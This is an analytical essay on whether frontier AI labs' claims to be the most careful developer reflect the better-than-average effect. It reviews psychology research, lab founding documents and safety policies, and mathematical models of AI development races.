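# AI labs' claims to be the safest developer and the better-than-average effect

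## The better-than-average effect and when it is an error

Several frontier labs, whose AI models are among the most capable, defend their work by arguing that advanced AI is coming anyway and that they will build it more carefully than their rivals would. These labs cannot all be the most careful, and psychologists have found for decades that most people rate themselves above average on traits such as safety and honesty. A lab's confidence in its own care may therefore partly reflect this common bias.

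The better-than-average effect is the finding that most members of a group rate themselves above the group's average or median. These ratings may or may not be wrong. Illusory superiority is the mistaken belief that one is better than others, so the term applies only when the ratings are wrong. The effect is less conclusive evidence of error than it seems, but writers often use the two terms interchangeably because it seems obvious that somebody must be mistaken if most people claim to be better than most people.

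*The trouble with overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence. A student who expects 90 marks and gets 70 has overestimated her performance. A student who expects to beat most of the class and finishes in the bottom half has "overplaced" herself. The third kind is being too sure that one's estimate is exact. Moore and Healy report that on difficult tasks, people overestimate their scores but wrongly believe that they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their scores but wrongly believe that they did better. Unrealistic optimism concerns what will happen to a person in the future, while the better-than-average effect concerns what the person is like now. The leaders of an AI lab could make any of these errors without the others. For example, they might overrate their safety methods while judging their rivals' methods to be just as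 good.

### What psychologists have measured

The best-known demonstration is Svenson's (1981) *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?* Svenson asked 81 people in the United States and 80 in Sweden to compare their driving with that of the other people in the experiment. Some rated how safely they drove, and others how skilfully. Svenson told them that somebody in the room had to be the least safe driver and somebody the safest, acknowledged that the question was hard because they didn't know how the others drove, and asked for their best estimate. Each person then placed themselves in one of ten bands, from the bottom tenth of the group to the top. Among the Americans, 88% put themselves in the safer half and 93% in the more skilful half. Among the Swedes, the figures were 77% and 69%.

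These were small groups, and for more than forty years nobody seems to have published a close replication with a large sample. *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers* (Koppel, Andersson and colleagues, 2023) reports one with 1,203 American drivers, who compared themselves with the other drivers in their state. On Svenson's scale, 93% placed themselves above the median for safety and 91% for skill. On a scale with a midpoint marked as average, the figures were 91% for safety and 78% for skill. Some of the original result for skill may therefore come from the lack of an "average" option, but most of it does not.

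Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019) looked beyond driving in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, which pooled 124 published articles with 291 separate samples and 965,307 participants. Five studies account for all but 45,160 of the participants. The average effect was 0.78 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.84. This means the typical gap between how people rate themselves and how they rate the average peer is about three quarters as large as the spread of such gaps from person to person. Zell and colleagues found little sign that journals had inflated the figure by favouring positive results. The effect was larger for personality traits than for abilities, and larger among European-Americans than among East Asians.

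People also seem to believe their flattering self-assessments. Zell and colleagues cite experiments in which participants bet money that they outranked others, and in which paying participants for accuracy did not remove the flattering self-assessments. A lab's founders can likewise sincerely believe they are more careful than others and still be biased, so evidence that they are honest does not show that they are right.

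### Vague traits and overlooked rivals

The better-than-average effect varies greatly from trait to trait, partly because some traits are vaguer than others. Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg (1989) had college students compare themselves with others at their university on traits such as "neat" and "sensitive". The effect is larger for vague traits, and their explanation is that people define a vague trait by whatever they themselves do well. For example, a patient driver may think good driving is mostly patience, while a driver with quick reflexes thinks it is mostly reflexes. Each may then rank himself near the top and be correct by his own definition. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) regard such self-serving definitions as crucial to results like that of a survey in which 94% of college professors said they did above-average work.

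According to Zell and colleagues, the effect is also stronger for good traits that people believe they can control, for traits they find important, and for traits that nobody can easily check from outside. Carefulness in building AI seems to be such a trait. One company may take it to mean testing a model for longer before release, another publishing more of its research, and a third keeping its models' weights secure, and there is no agreed way to weigh these against each other.

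For rare and difficult skills, such as juggling or computer programming, people tend to rate themselves below average. The usual explanation is egocentrism: people focus on their own ability and barely consider anyone else's, so a clumsy juggler ranks herself near the bottom even though almost nobody can juggle. Making advanced AI safe is certainly difficult, and a lab's staff could underrate themselves against their rivals for the same reason if they thought of it as a skill they were struggling with. If they thought of it as a matter of character, such as taking risks seriously, the research on traits would be the better guide. People seem to talk about being responsible more as a matter of character than of skill, though this is a judgment rather than a measured result.

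An experiment published by Camerer and Lovallo in 1999 shows a more specific form of neglecting other people. Subjects acted as firms deciding whether to enter a market. The experimenters then ranked the entrants, in some rounds at random and in others by their scores on a test, and entering paid better than staying out only for those near the top. More people entered when the ranking depended on skill, and this difference was much larger among subjects who had volunteered knowing that skill would decide their pay. These volunteers had good reason to think they were better at the test than people in general, but they did not allow for the fact that their rivals had volunteered for the same reason.

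Camerer and Lovallo took the extra entry as a sign of overconfidence. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2009) dispute this in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* They argue that entering is a mistake only if entrants can expect to lose money, and that on their reading of the data, expected profits stayed positive. This is a fair objection to treating high entry as an error in itself, but positive profits alone do not explain why the volunteers, who faced stiffer competition, entered most.

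### How most people can be right to rank themselves above average

A majority can be above average simply because the distribution is skewed. If four drivers have one accident each and a fifth has 16, the average is 4, and four of the five are safer than average. Real accident records are skewed in the same way. Elvik (2013), in *Can it be true that most drivers are safer than the average driver?*, gives data sets in which about 70% to 90% of drivers are safer than the mean, because most drivers have no accidents in a period of one to three years and a minority have several.

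A skewed distribution can put most people above the mean, but no more than half of a group can be strictly above the median. Svenson asked people for their position in the group, so a skewed average cannot explain those results. It can explain some results in studies that ask people to compare themselves with "the average person" without defining "average".

Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, make a deeper objection, which applies to the median as well. More than half of a group can reasonably believe that they are probably in the top half, even though at most half can be. Their worked example, from the working paper *Overconfidence?* (2007), again concerns drivers. In a large population, a third of drivers are highly skilled and never cause an accident, a third have medium skill and cause one in a given period with probability 2/5, and a third have low skill and cause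 one with probability 4/5. Everyone knows these figures, but at first nobody knows their own skill level. Then everyone drives for one period.

The share of drivers who have no accident is 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3/5 + 1/3 × 1/5 = 3/5. A driver who had no accident works out the chance that he is highly skilled by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. He divides 1/3, the share of all drivers who are highly skilled and had no accident, by 3/5 and gets 5/9. The full set of beliefs is as follows.

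| Driver's true skill | Chance of causing an accident | Belief after no accident | Belief after an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 5/9 | 0 |
| Medium | 2/5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Low | 4/5 | 1/9 | 2/3 |

So 60% of the drivers believe, without any mistake in reasoning, that they are more likely than not in the top third. All the drivers' beliefs taken together also match the true proportion, since 60% give themselves a 5/9 chance of being in the top third and 40% give themselves no chance, which averages to exactly one third. A psychologist who asked these drivers only whether they drove better than average would record a clear better-than-average effect and might well report a bias that was not there.

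Benoît and Dubra argue that better-than-average data alone cannot settle whether people are overconfident, and they say explicitly that they are not defending people as well calibrated. They also worked out what kind of data could settle it. *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2013) gives one version of the condition. Suppose a fraction x of a group each believe they have at least a probability q of being in the top fraction y, where q is larger than y. Rational people can hold these beliefs if and only if q times x is no greater than y. For example, if seven people out of ten each had an even chance of finishing in the top three, an average of three and a half of them would finish there, which is impossible because there are only three places. If six people had that chance, the average would be exactly three.

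This test is very weak for the claim to be in the top half, because nearly everybody can rationally think it slightly more likely than not that they belong there. The test is stricter for stronger claims. Of Svenson's American drivers, 82.5% put themselves in the top 30%. If they meant that they had at least a 50% chance of belonging there, the product of 82.5% and 50% is about 41%, well above 30%, and they were overconfident as a group. If they were reporting something else, such as the average of all the positions they thought possible, their answers could still be rational. We can't tell from Svenson's form which they meant.

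Benoît and colleagues therefore had people bet. Before an easy quiz of mathematics and logic puzzles, 129 people chose between a $10 prize for scoring in the top half and a 50% chance of winning $10 by drawing from a bag of poker chips. About 74% bet on their score. When they had to finish in the top 30% to win, about 52% chose that bet over the same draw, which is within the rational limit of 60%. In 2009, the three researchers reported that, based on the bets, they could not reject the hypothesis that the subjects were perfectly rational. The 2013 version compares the bets with the scores. At least half of those who bet on the top 30% should have finished there, but only 32.8% did.

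In a second experiment, 74 students stated their probability of finishing in the top half. In a rational group, these probabilities must average 50%, or slightly under 52% with the rounding the experimenters required. They averaged 67.2%. Students who had answered all five practice questions correctly gave themselves a 71% chance on average, and 71% of them finished in the top half. Those who had answered three or four correctly gave themselves about the same chance, but only around 40% of them finished in the top half.

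This is good evidence of real illusory superiority, though the task was narrow and the stakes were small. Benoît and colleagues note that people may enjoy betting on themselves, and that overstating one's chances by 30 percentage points in the second experiment cost less than 54 cents on average. They also count Moore and Healy's experiments among the proper tests that found no such error. For judging any single claimant, the most useful finding seems to be that the confident students were wrong as a group, but the best of them were right and sounded like the rest. Zell and colleagues cite a synthesis in which people's ratings of their own ability had a correlation of only 0.29 with measured performance, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect match, so a self-rating is only weakly informative.

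### Researchers rating their own ethics

Drivers and quiz-takers are not very similar to the people who run AI labs. The closest evidence on scientists comes from *Bounded research ethicality* (Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög, 2024), a survey of researchers and doctoral students at Swedish universities. Of the 33,290 people invited, 11,050 replied. Respondents first read eight rules of good research practice from the Swedish Research Council, including telling the truth about their research, being open about methods and commercial interests, and trying to do no harm to people, animals or the environment. They then rated how much they followed good practice compared with other researchers in their field, on a scale from 1 ("much less") to 7 ("much more"), with "as much as other researchers" in the middle.

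About 44% of respondents rated themselves better than their colleagues, 55% rated themselves equal, and fewer than 1% rated themselves worse. The average rating was 0.65 points above the midpoint, an effect of 0.74 standard deviations, which is close to the figure Zell and colleagues found for the general literature. It ranged from 0.60 in the humanities to 0.88 in medicine. Training in weighing evidence and a written list of rules evidently did little to prevent the effect, even though the rules should have left respondents less room to define good practice for themselves.

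Lindkvist and colleagues conclude that researchers hold inflated beliefs, since a majority cannot be better than the median, but their survey results do not quite prove it. If 55% of a field behave alike, 44% behave better and 1% worse, the median researcher is one of the 55%, and everyone has answered correctly. Still, suspiciously few researchers rated themselves below their peers. In the example of the drivers, two fifths of the population had received bad news about themselves and knew that they were probably below average, whereas hardly any Swedish researcher reported such news. If the 55% thought they had even odds of being in the more ethical half of their field, the 44% could rationally claim only slightly better than even odds, and it is hard to believe that this is all they meant. Two thirds of those invited also did not answer, and conscientious researchers may have been more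 likely to reply.

The survey's second question, which asked respondents to compare their own field with other fields, is more relevant to companies. In response, 29% said that researchers in their field followed good practice more, 8% said less, and 63% saw no difference. The effect was 0.35 standard deviations, so respondents favored their field about half as strongly as they favored themselves. An AI lab is a smaller and more deliberately chosen group than an academic discipline, and its staff compare it with a few rivals they can name. Zell and colleagues excluded comparisons with a few specific others from their pooled figure, though they cite studies in which people also rated themselves above particular individuals.

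## The argument that a more careful lab should build advanced AI

A frontier lab that defends its work on safety grounds is making a comparison much like the Swedish researchers', except that it compares itself with particular rivals and then acts on the answer. The safest-developer argument is the reasoning that a lab should build advanced AI because rivals would otherwise build it less carefully. Labs tend to state it in a sentence or two, but it needs four premises:

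1. Other developers will build advanced AI whether or not this lab does.
2. This lab would be more careful than its replacement rival, the developer that would take its place at the frontier if it stayed out.
3. Being at the frontier lets the lab do safety research and influence other developers.
4. These gains outweigh any harm the lab does by speeding up the race.

Illusory superiority bears most directly on premise 2. But a lab that judged its own care accurately could still be wrong to build advanced AI if others would not have built it anyway, if the lab learned little and influenced nobody, or if it sped up the race too much.

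### OpenAI's founding emails and Charter

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages from Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts. A month later Altman proposed that a new organization, which became OpenAI, should create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". This "distributed" future seemed to him the safest.

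Altman stated premise 1 but assumed premise 2, since he gave no reason to think Google would be less careful. Musk gave one in February 2016, though it concerned who would control the AI rather than whether anyone could control it. He told Greg Brockman, another founder, that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind, Google's AI lab, won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

The founders soon had the same worry about each other. In September 2017, while they were negotiating a new company structure, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, sent Musk and Altman an email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. They agreed with Musk that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. But they added that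 the proposed structure would let Musk become a dictator too if he chose. They also told Altman that they had been unable to fully trust his judgment during the talks.

Despite this, they seem to have remained confident in OpenAI as a whole. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that "we uniquely are on trajectory to solving safety", at least in broad strokes, within three years. He called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool" and contrasted real work on safety with the "fig leaf" at other institutions.

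The rest of the argument is in the OpenAI Charter, which Altman sent to Musk in draft on 2 April 2018. It includes premise 3, that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI's leaders also worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for precautions. To prevent this, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would vary from case to case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

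### Anthropic's "calculated bet"

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is mostly a defense of premise 3, and it gives four reasons why safety research needs the largest models:

- The most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One example is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from written principles with less human feedback.
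- Researchers need to see how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

The company also admitted that this creates "a difficult trade-off". Research meant to make AI safe could speed up the release of dangerous systems, but too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying models far behind the frontier. Anthropic said it generally did not publish research that makes models more capable. It also said it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, releasing it to the public only once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed.

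*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, gives the shortest official version of the whole argument. It calls the company's position "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, labs that care about safety should be among those building the most advanced models, rather than leave that position to less careful developers. It adds that commercial success is central to the mission because it pays for frontier research and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

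In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes this influence as a "Race to the Top", in which a lab shows that responsible practices are possible and competition then pushes others to copy them. For example, when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He also says this works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Premise 4 is his claim that Anthropic has nonetheless reduced overall risk compared with a world in which it did not exist.

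### What each lab means by "safe"

The labs mean different things when they claim to be careful. OpenAI's founders were initially concerned that one person or company would control AGI. Anthropic has put more weight on the technical problem of getting a highly capable system to pursue the goals its makers intended, and on the disruption that rapid progress could cause.

Two of OpenAI's founders later started their own labs. Musk launched xAI in July 2023 and said its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. He argued at the launch that an AI with this goal would be safe because it would find a universe with humanity in it more interesting than one without. Sutskever launched Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Their launch statement described safety as an engineering problem to solve alongside capabilities. They planned to advance capabilities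 as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. They said the company would have a single product so that short-term commercial pressure could not interfere.

Anthropic regards commercial success as a means to safety, while Safe Superintelligence treats commercial pressure as a threat to it. Each lab can sincerely rank itself first by its own definition of safety, as people do when they rate themselves on other vague traits. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

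### Whether advanced AI is coming anyway

Premise 1 can mean that somebody will build advanced AI eventually, or that somebody will build it at about the same time whether or not this lab does. The first claim is much easier to defend, but it is a much weaker justification for the lab to build it. If staying out would delay advanced AI by several years, those years might be worth more than anything the lab could do at the frontier.

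Some of the labs' sharpest critics accept the first claim and reject the second. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that the project would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. The United States would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

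Amodei replies that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable", but his three reasons mostly support "undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it is possible to build it safely. The first reason depends on what others will do, but the other two would be reasons to build AI even if nobody else were trying. Anthropic's case therefore seems to rely less on the claim that "AI is coming anyway" than the passage in the constitution implies.

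Amodei also no longer treats the speed of progress as fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. He now thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, and he wants companies and governments to coordinate to gain them. This is consistent with premise 1 if one lab cannot slow the field but many together can. In that case, the premise describes what happens when labs fail to coordinate, which they can partly influence.

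A new lab can also make premise 1 more likely to be true by entering the field. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's staff, and asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk told Brockman that they would get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". In January 2018 Brockman reported that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that there was a "very large appetite" to invest. OpenAI had been founded in the belief that AGI was coming, and it was now spreading that belief and raising money to build AGI.

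OpenAI's openness may have had a similar effect. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk that same month that a lab which published its research but could not seriously compete "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and apply it at far greater scale. Some of the evidence that progress was inevitable also came from people who were helping to produce that progress. According to Anthropic, several of its future founders worked out scaling laws in 2019, showing that models improve predictably as they get larger, and the same team then led the training of OpenAI's GPT-3.

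None of this shows that advanced AI would have come much later without OpenAI. Google was already far ahead in early 2018. By Karpathy's account, it had submitted 83 papers to a leading AI conference, while the top universities had submitted 20 to 30 each. A company that refuses work can also be replaced quickly. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department cut off its use of Claude. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. But OpenAI could step in so fast only because it was already a frontier lab, and supplying an existing product is much easier than replacing such a lab. In the same article Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk,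 says of the AI companies that "it's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place". He argues that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

### What the labs have done with their place at the frontier

The research half of premise 3 looks fairly strong. Amodei calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, and compares addressing alignment risks with the models of 2023 to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If he is right, safety researchers need access to the most capable models, but it is less clear that they need to build them. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the access of an employee. These evaluators can study frontier models without adding a competitor to the race, though they depend on a frontier lab agreeing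 to give them access.

Influence is harder to judge, and the best evidence is the labs' promises. OpenAI pledged to stop competing with a safer project and assist it, but does not appear to have invoked the pledge for any rival. It still competes with Anthropic, which has perhaps the most obvious claim to be "safety-conscious". The pledge has always left OpenAI to decide whether another project shares its values and is close enough to success, and a lab that overrates its own care relative to its rivals' would rarely conclude that it should step aside.

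Safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie a model's capabilities to the protections it requires, have done better. Holden Karnofsky developed the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and later joined Anthropic. Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. This is good evidence that a practice can spread from one lab to others and then into law. It is weaker evidence that the originator of a practice must build frontier models, because METR helped develop this one without building them, although some frontier lab had to adopt it first.

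The policy also changed Anthropic's own conduct. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits it with making Claude more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) in areas such as biological weapons. He believes the company would not have reached that level of resistance without a very similar policy, but he is less sure that the result was worth all the effort.

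The most demanding commitment in Anthropic's original policy was to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment and commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong protections, it will delay as needed to match them. Neither situation covers a close race against a less careful rival, which the safest-developer argument usually assumes. Version 3.4, from July 2026, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

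Anthropic's stated reason is "a collective action problem". The company argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the responsible ones lose their ability to do safety research. It said that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive telling TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

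Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives further reasons. The old policy seemed to require protecting models against state-backed attackers once they reached capabilities that Anthropic's leaders thought reasonably likely within two years. He saw no plausible way to do that in time without a pause, possibly lasting years, or something equivalent. He also expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous. In May 2025, for instance, Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that one risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic had stopped work in such conditions, outsiders would mostly have seen it as a false alarm.

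He also points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that METR's original proposal allowed companies to continue if rivals would not stop. But he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the common impression that it had bound itself to pause. These are reasonable arguments against a rigid promise, but they also count against premise 3, because they imply that competitors can pull the careful lab toward their pace, as well as the other way round.

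Nine months later, Anthropic did delay a model. It put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Amodei's announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He could extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research and development.

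The AI Futures Project estimated how much these steps would slow the field. Lifland reports that, in its model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate the project thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Keeping to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

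The estimate of two to three days is a forecast from a model, and it measures only time gained. It leaves out any progress Anthropic makes during the six-week delay on protecting and aligning its next model, which was the delay's main purpose. Amodei described American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic was slowing down without a commanding lead, which seems to go beyond what the February policy required. This is evidence that the company will accept some disadvantage for the sake of safety. It would be evidence of a Race to the Top only if other labs followed.

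## What race models say about a lab that joins because it is careful

Premise 4 is that a careful lab does more good by taking part in the race than harm by speeding it up. The nearest thing to a test of this is a mathematical model of such a race, in which researchers can add or remove a competitor and work out how the risk changes. They rely on models because nobody can rerun the past decade without OpenAI or Anthropic to see whether those labs made the race safer.

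*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the best known of these models. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level, so the losers' precautions don't change these probabilities.

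The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 10, a team that drops all its precautions gains only one point, while teams' capabilities can differ by up to ten. If µ is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any completely safe team, whatever their capabilities.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, a number from 0 to 1. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

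Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which no team knows any team's capability, even its own. They think this is close to real AI research, since organizations know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε:

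- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win replaces a rival's win, worth s(1 − e) on average, with its own, worth s. The difference is se, so the gain is εse/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The cost is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which rises with enmity and with the number of teams.

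### Adding a careful team

If µ = 1 and e = 0.5, then with two teams en is 1, so both choose complete safety and there is no risk. With three teams, each team's safety level s falls to 2/3 and the risk rises to 1/3. The risk rises even though the third team is no more reckless than the others, because its entry reduces each team's chance of winning and so leaves each with less to lose by cutting its own precautions.

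The founders of a careful lab would object that they would not behave like the other teams. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider such a team, but their rules are enough to work out what would happen if the newcomer fixed its safety at 1. If the other two stayed at 2/3, the newcomer would win only if its capability exceeded each of theirs by more than 1/3. It would therefore win 8/81 of races, or about 10%, compared with 33% for an ordinary third team. Because it would rarely win, the total risk would fall only from 33% to 30%.

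If the other teams believed the newcomer, they would do better to raise their safety to about 0.85, and the total risk would be about 12%. Each would win more often than in a race of three ordinary teams, so it would have more to lose from causing a disaster. Losing to a completely safe team is also less bad than losing to a careless one.

| Teams in the race | Safety of the ordinary teams | Risk of disaster |
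|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary teams | 1 | 0% |
| Three ordinary teams | 0.67 | 33% |
| Two ordinary teams and a completely safe one, no adjustment | 0.67 | 30% |
| Two ordinary teams and a completely safe one, with adjustment | 0.85 | 12% |

In this example, even a perfectly careful newcomer makes the race more dangerous than it would have been without a third team. It makes the race safer only if it keeps out an ordinary rival that would otherwise have joined. If the other teams adjust to the newcomer's caution, joining reduces the expected risk when the chance of such a rival is above about 36%. If they don't adjust, the chance has to be above 90%. Premise 4 therefore depends heavily on premise 1, that others will build advanced AI anyway, and on whether rivals trust the newcomer's promise to be careful.

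### What the teams know about each other

The zero-risk starting point depends on teams not knowing their own capability. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', a team with capability c chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams cut corners because they seldom win, so their own lapses in safety seldom matter to them.

If every team's capability is public, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It gains from doing so only if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), the value to it of letting the leader win. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, so it chooses almost no safety when the top two teams are nearly level.

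The formulas for these cases give the following risks when e is 0.5.

| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, three teams | µ = 6, two teams | µ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 63% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 53% | 8.1% | 19% |

More teams usually mean more risk, but when teams know only their own capability and µ is 6, five teams are safer than two. The best of many teams is usually capable enough to take full precautions. With two teams, a team cuts corners if its capability is below 1.5. The winner is below that level only if both teams are, which has a probability of 1/16. With five teams, the level rises to 3, so more of them cut corners, but the probability that all five are below it is only 1/32. If the winner does cut corners, it also cuts safety less on average with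 five teams, by 1/6 instead of 1/3.

Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance is always safest, because with more information some teams learn that they are weak or that a rival is close. This result may partly reflect their assumption that the slightest lead decides the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, while those who learn they are close cut corners.

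Frontier labs can test each other's released models and know roughly where they stand, so their situation seems closer to the case of public information than to total ignorance. With public information, two teams with µ = 1 already run a 42% risk, and an ordinary third team adds 11 percentage points, compared with 33 under total ignorance. Joining does less harm mostly because the race is already dangerous with two teams.

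### When each team thinks its rivals are careless

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team correctly predicts how safe the others will be. The better-than-average effect suggests a different assumption. The following illustration builds on their model but is not a result from their paper.

Suppose each team believes that its rivals' safety is lower than its own by an amount d. In fact all the teams are equally safe, so each suffers from illusory superiority. No team knows any capabilities, and each still expects to win with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by ε therefore still costs ε/n. But each team now thinks a rival's win is worth only (s − d)(1 − e), so the apparent benefit of replacing that win with its own is s − (s − d)(1 − e), or se + d(1 − e). Multiplying by ε/µ and setting the result equal to the cost gives

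s = (µ/n − d(1 − e))/e,

as long as the answer lies between 0 and 1 and d is no larger than s. With three teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 and d = 0.2, safety falls from 0.67 to 0.47, and the risk of disaster rises from 33% to 53%. Each team cuts its precautions to keep AI out of careless hands, and so becomes more careless itself.

If enmity is 1, the mistake changes nothing, because a rival's success is worthless to the team. But it can make teams race when they care little who wins. When enmity is 0.1 and beliefs are accurate, three teams choose complete safety. If each underestimates the others' safety by 0.3, the risk is 37%, although an error of 0.2 creates none. A lab's founders can therefore be sincere when they say they only want AI to go well, and still cut corners because they underestimate their rivals' safety.

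Holding each team's expected chance of winning at 1/n is a simplification. A team that thinks its rivals take fewer precautions should also expect them to be faster and to win more often. It would then have even less to lose by taking fewer precautions itself, and the risk in the three-team example would be 67% instead of 53%. The illustration also gives every team the same fixed error, whereas real labs could correct their errors by examining each other's safety work.

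### Firms with budgets

Unlike the teams in these examples, the firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) each have a budget to divide between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more firms, they spend a larger share of it on speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

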